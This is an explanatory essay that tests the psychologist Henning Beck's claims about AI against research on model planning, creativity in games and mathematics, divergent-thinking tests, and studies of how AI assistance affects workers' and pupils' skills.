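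Evidence that a language model can plan ahead challenges Beck's claim that people, unlike AI, think from the end. Lindsey and colleagues tested for planning in rhymes by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end.

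When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended the line with the planted word. One line about moonlight had originally ended in "night" but now led to a green meadow. So the model sometimes does have the end in mind, to use Beck's phrase, although it still writes one token at a time. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either their method missed the rest or the model does not always plan.

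Wanting something for its own sake is much harder to test. If a chatbot with access to a computer met Beck's World of Warcraft standard by opening the game unasked and writing that it was enjoying itself, it might be having fun. But it could also behave this way without any enjoyment, because it has learned from countless messages by people who enjoy games, and its developers may have rewarded it for showing initiative. Examining the model's internal workings would not settle the question either, because a model needs some representation of enjoyment just to write about other people's.

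Mitchell and Krakauer cite a scholar who thinks that intelligence and agency "are the wrong categories" for language models, and that the models are more like libraries or encyclopedias. The comparison suited the chatbots of 2022 better than it suits an agent that corrects its own code, but language models may still be like libraries in not wanting anything.

Hinton disagrees. He argued in Toronto in June 2025 that language models can have subjective experience and are "quite close" to humans in consciousness, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree" on the same stage. Hinton returned to the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 26 May 2026, and MIT IMES's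 *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) summarises his view that people have the wrong idea of how subjective experience works.

Hinton has often explained this with a robot that has a camera and an arm. Somebody puts a prism in front of the lens, and the robot points to the wrong place. When told about the prism, it replies that the object is straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. Hinton says the robot is using "subjective experience" just as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its perception to be correct. Beck could accept all of this and still deny that the robot felt anything, and no further test of its pointing or answers would prove him wrong.

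Beck's claim that AI has no intentions is therefore wrong if an intention is a goal that guides action or a plan for what comes next. If an intention has to be a wish of the system's own, he can fairly say that nobody has shown that AI has one. Lacking such a wish would matter for experiential understanding and for whether a chatbot means what it writes. But an agent that finds and fixes the fault in a program has shown functional understanding of the program, whether or not it cares about the result.

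## What Beck thinks people will still do better

Beck's list of human strengths has changed little in ten years. In 2016 he told TÜV NORD that no computer would take over what people do best, which is developing ideas and dealing with other people. In the undated Munich Re interview he said that the brain is "always better" where data are scarce, the situation is uncertain or other people are involved, and that computers do better where data are plentiful and measurable. In the interview that mentions ChatGPT, he added that people question things. That interview probably dates from 2023, because it refers to his talk at "this year's" customer forum, which CAS Software held on 29 June 2023.

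### Creativity by definition

When TÜV NORD asked whether computers could be creative, Beck ruled it out "by definition". He said creativity means breaking rules, which computers can't do. In his view, they can win at chess, but only people can invent a new form of it.

Beck can't establish what a machine will produce from a definition alone. His argument also relies on the factual claim that computers never break rules, and whether that is true depends on which rules he means. A computer does carry out its instructions step by step, but nerve cells follow the laws of chemistry just as strictly, and Beck doesn't conclude that people are uncreative. The rules that inventors break are the conventions of a field, such as the old assumption that a carriage needs a horse. A program can follow all its instructions and still produce something that breaks a convention.

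The definition is also too broad, since it would count a toddler who chews a chess piece as creative for breaking the rules of chess. Psychologists usually call a product creative if it is new and in some way useful or fitting. Under that definition, finding out whether programs can be creative means looking at what they have made.

Programs were inventing new forms of chess long before 2016. In 1992 the computer scientist Barney Pell described a program that generated rules for chess-like games with unfamiliar pieces and goals, so that game-playing programs would have to play games nobody had prepared them for. Pell's generator did not assess whether the games were any good.

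Ludi, a program by the Australian researcher Cameron Browne, invented games by combining and altering the rules of existing ones. It played each new game against itself and scored the result for qualities such as how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Of the 1,389 games it produced, 19 were worth playing. One of them, Yavalath, was created in 2007 and went on sale in 2009. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses, so a player can threaten a four and force the opponent to block it with a move that completes a losing three.

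Browne chose the problem of inventing new board games, gave Ludi a vocabulary of rules and based its scoring on what human players liked. But he didn't tell it to combine a rule that four in a row wins with a rule that three in a row loses. Beck might answer that Browne was the inventor and Ludi his tool. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it is harder to defend for a general-purpose model that nobody built for the problem it solved.

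### Two counterexamples in mathematics

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement known for almost 80 years, a rescaled grid, gives

n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least

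n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but it doesn't shrink, so for large enough n the new arrangements beat the old grid by any factor one cares to name.

Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, the Gaussian integers. The model replaced it with a sequence of ever more complicated systems from algebraic number theory. In their commentary *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians call this unlimited growth in complexity a novel ingredient. They also point out that the sequences were already in the literature and that earlier mathematicians had thought of using such number systems. Nobody had made the idea work, perhaps partly because most experts believed Erdős's conjecture.

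Mathematicians describe the achievement differently. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Both can be right, because the model used known tools where hardly anyone expected them to work, and a good deal of admired human mathematics does the same. The proof went against a belief experts had held for decades, but it broke no rule of logic, since a proof that did would be worthless. Beck's definition therefore fits mathematics badly even when people do it.

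Erdős posed this problem, and OpenAI's staff chose to run the model on a collection of his open questions. The company said in its announcement that people still choose the problems that matter.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomials, formulas built only from addition and multiplication, that move every point of a space to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or shrink the space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formulas flatten nothing and can be undone within a small neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that other polynomials could then undo them across the whole space.

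On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points map to the same point, so no formula can reverse the map. The result extends to every higher dimension and leaves the two-dimensional case open. Alpöge's announcement credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the formulas, and a person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

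People chose the problem every time, which fits Beck's view that questioning is a human strength. But this is weak evidence that machines can't question, because these programs were given a task and nobody found out what they would have picked on their own. Many mathematicians have also spent years on questions that Erdős set. And ChatGPT's suggestions for further research at first impressed Gabriele Lohmann.

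### A word test with 100,000 people

A few spectacular results say little about how models compare with ordinary people. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on a short test. The task, which the researchers chose, is to name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists, and compares seven of the words in pairs:

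score = 100 × average of (1 − similarity) over all 21 pairs

Naming "cat" and "dog" adds little to the score, while naming "cat" and "treaty" adds a lot. GPT-4, a model from 2023, beat the average person. But the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still. Skilled human writers also did better than the models on stories and poems.

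These models are old by December 2026 standards, so the ranking may no longer hold. The researchers also found that one version of GPT-4 put "ocean" in over 90 per cent of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. The model's lists look inventive individually but are much alike. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes unlikely words more probable, improved the scores. The test measures only one ingredient of creativity, since a list of unrelated nouns isn't useful.

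### Little data and other people

Beck told CAS that AI is useless without data, and that people are far ahead wherever there is nothing to measure, as with ideas, trust, hope or happiness. But a trained language model can often handle a new case from a short description, so it is too strong to say that people are "always better" with little data. In the customer-support study that Januschewsky cites against Beck, for example, the AI assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which a given employee had seldom met but which had come up often enough in the software's training data. Beck's point holds up better for problems that are new to everybody.

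Beck told CAS Software that chatbots had made customer service clearly better, but that people still most like to deal with people. He mentioned that the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo had twice as many Instagram followers as all the Premier League clubs together. His claim is about what people prefer, so it could stay true even if machines became better at the job. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people did, but the same replies had less effect when the recipients believed that they came from AI. The preference Beck describes is real, then, but it doesn't show that people are better at finding the right words.

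### "Well thought" instead of "hand-thought"

Beck gave his most recent position in an interview with the Austrian technology site futurezone, published before his Vienna keynote of 18 November 2026. The headline was "KI macht schlaue Menschen schlauer und dumme Menschen dümmer" (AI makes clever people cleverer and stupid people more stupid). According to Januschewsky, who wrote a reply two days after the keynote, Beck meant clever and stupid ways of using AI, not anyone's intelligence.

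The writer Dirk von Gehlen proposed "handgedacht" (hand-thought) as a seal of quality for ideas that come from people. Beck would prefer "gut gedacht" (well thought), and doesn't mind whether an idea came from a person, a machine or both. In 2016 Beck said that people, not computers, develop new ideas. He seems to have dropped that claim, or at least stopped caring about it.

Beck now argues from economics instead. He says AI makes it cheaper to act intelligently, and nobody can earn money with something cheap, but questioning and creativity will stay scarce and therefore valuable. The repeated "ocean" gives him some support, because if everyone draws on a few similar models, an unusual idea becomes worth more. But questioning may not stay scarce if models get good at it, and the mathematical results make it risky to assume they won't.

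Beck also says that technology has never made people think less and has always brought more work and new problems. The futurezone interview opens with Plato's story of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. In 2016 Beck called it an illusion that technology makes brains slower. He said that devices store phone numbers and look up timetables, which leaves people more time for what they are good at.

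Januschewsky agrees with much of this but thinks Beck reassures people too early. He argues that writing took over storing information, while a language model takes over thinking, including weighing arguments and drawing conclusions. People as a whole may be more mobile than ever, but a driver who always uses satellite navigation has more trouble finding the way home without it. His main claim is that AI evens out people's results while the gaps between their skills widen. These gaps don't show in finished work until the AI makes a mistake that nobody in the firm notices.

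### What the studies show about skill

Januschewsky's claim about results is well supported. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, agents with access solved 15 per cent more problems per hour. In the 2023 working paper that Januschewsky cites, beginners and weaker agents gained 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

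Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks such as developing a new shoe, consultants who had scored below average without AI improved by 43 per cent with it, and the others by 17 per cent, which narrowed the gap between them. The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI got it right 84 per cent of the time, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

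His claim about skills is much harder to support. The consultants did not work without AI again afterwards, so their experiment shows that people can trust a wrong answer, but not how AI affects lasting skill. The support study comes closer to testing this because the assistant sometimes broke down. During these failures, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, the opposite of what Januschewsky fears, but the breakdowns were too short to show what years of use would do.

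Januschewsky's other two sources are about thinking. In a study published in 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers to describe 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who trusted themselves more reported more. The survey recorded people's own impressions at one point in time, so it can't show whether trust reduces effort or whether easy tasks produce both high trust and little effort.

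In the fourth study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay. Weaker connectivity is to be expected when software does some of the writing, and it isn't damage. In a later session, nine people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their connectivity was lower than that of people who had already written unaided three times. But nine people is a very small sample, and they were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment.

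Other researchers share the worry. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz macht unser Gehirn träge* (2026) reports warnings that mental abilities could wither if AI does people's reading and thinking, but long-term evidence is scarce. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) describes a reanalysis of 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 told participants the right answer afterward, so few participants had a chance to learn when to trust the AI.

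Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested skill more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They let nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practise mathematics with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4, then gave them all an exam without AI. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. A second version withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had prepared. Its users did 127 per cent better in practice than pupils without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

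This supports Beck's headline better than his reassurance. Whether the same technology harmed learning or left it intact depended on how the chatbot's design let pupils use it, not on their attitude. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned any less. Beck's advice to use AI critically is sound, but hard to follow for someone who hasn't noticed a problem.
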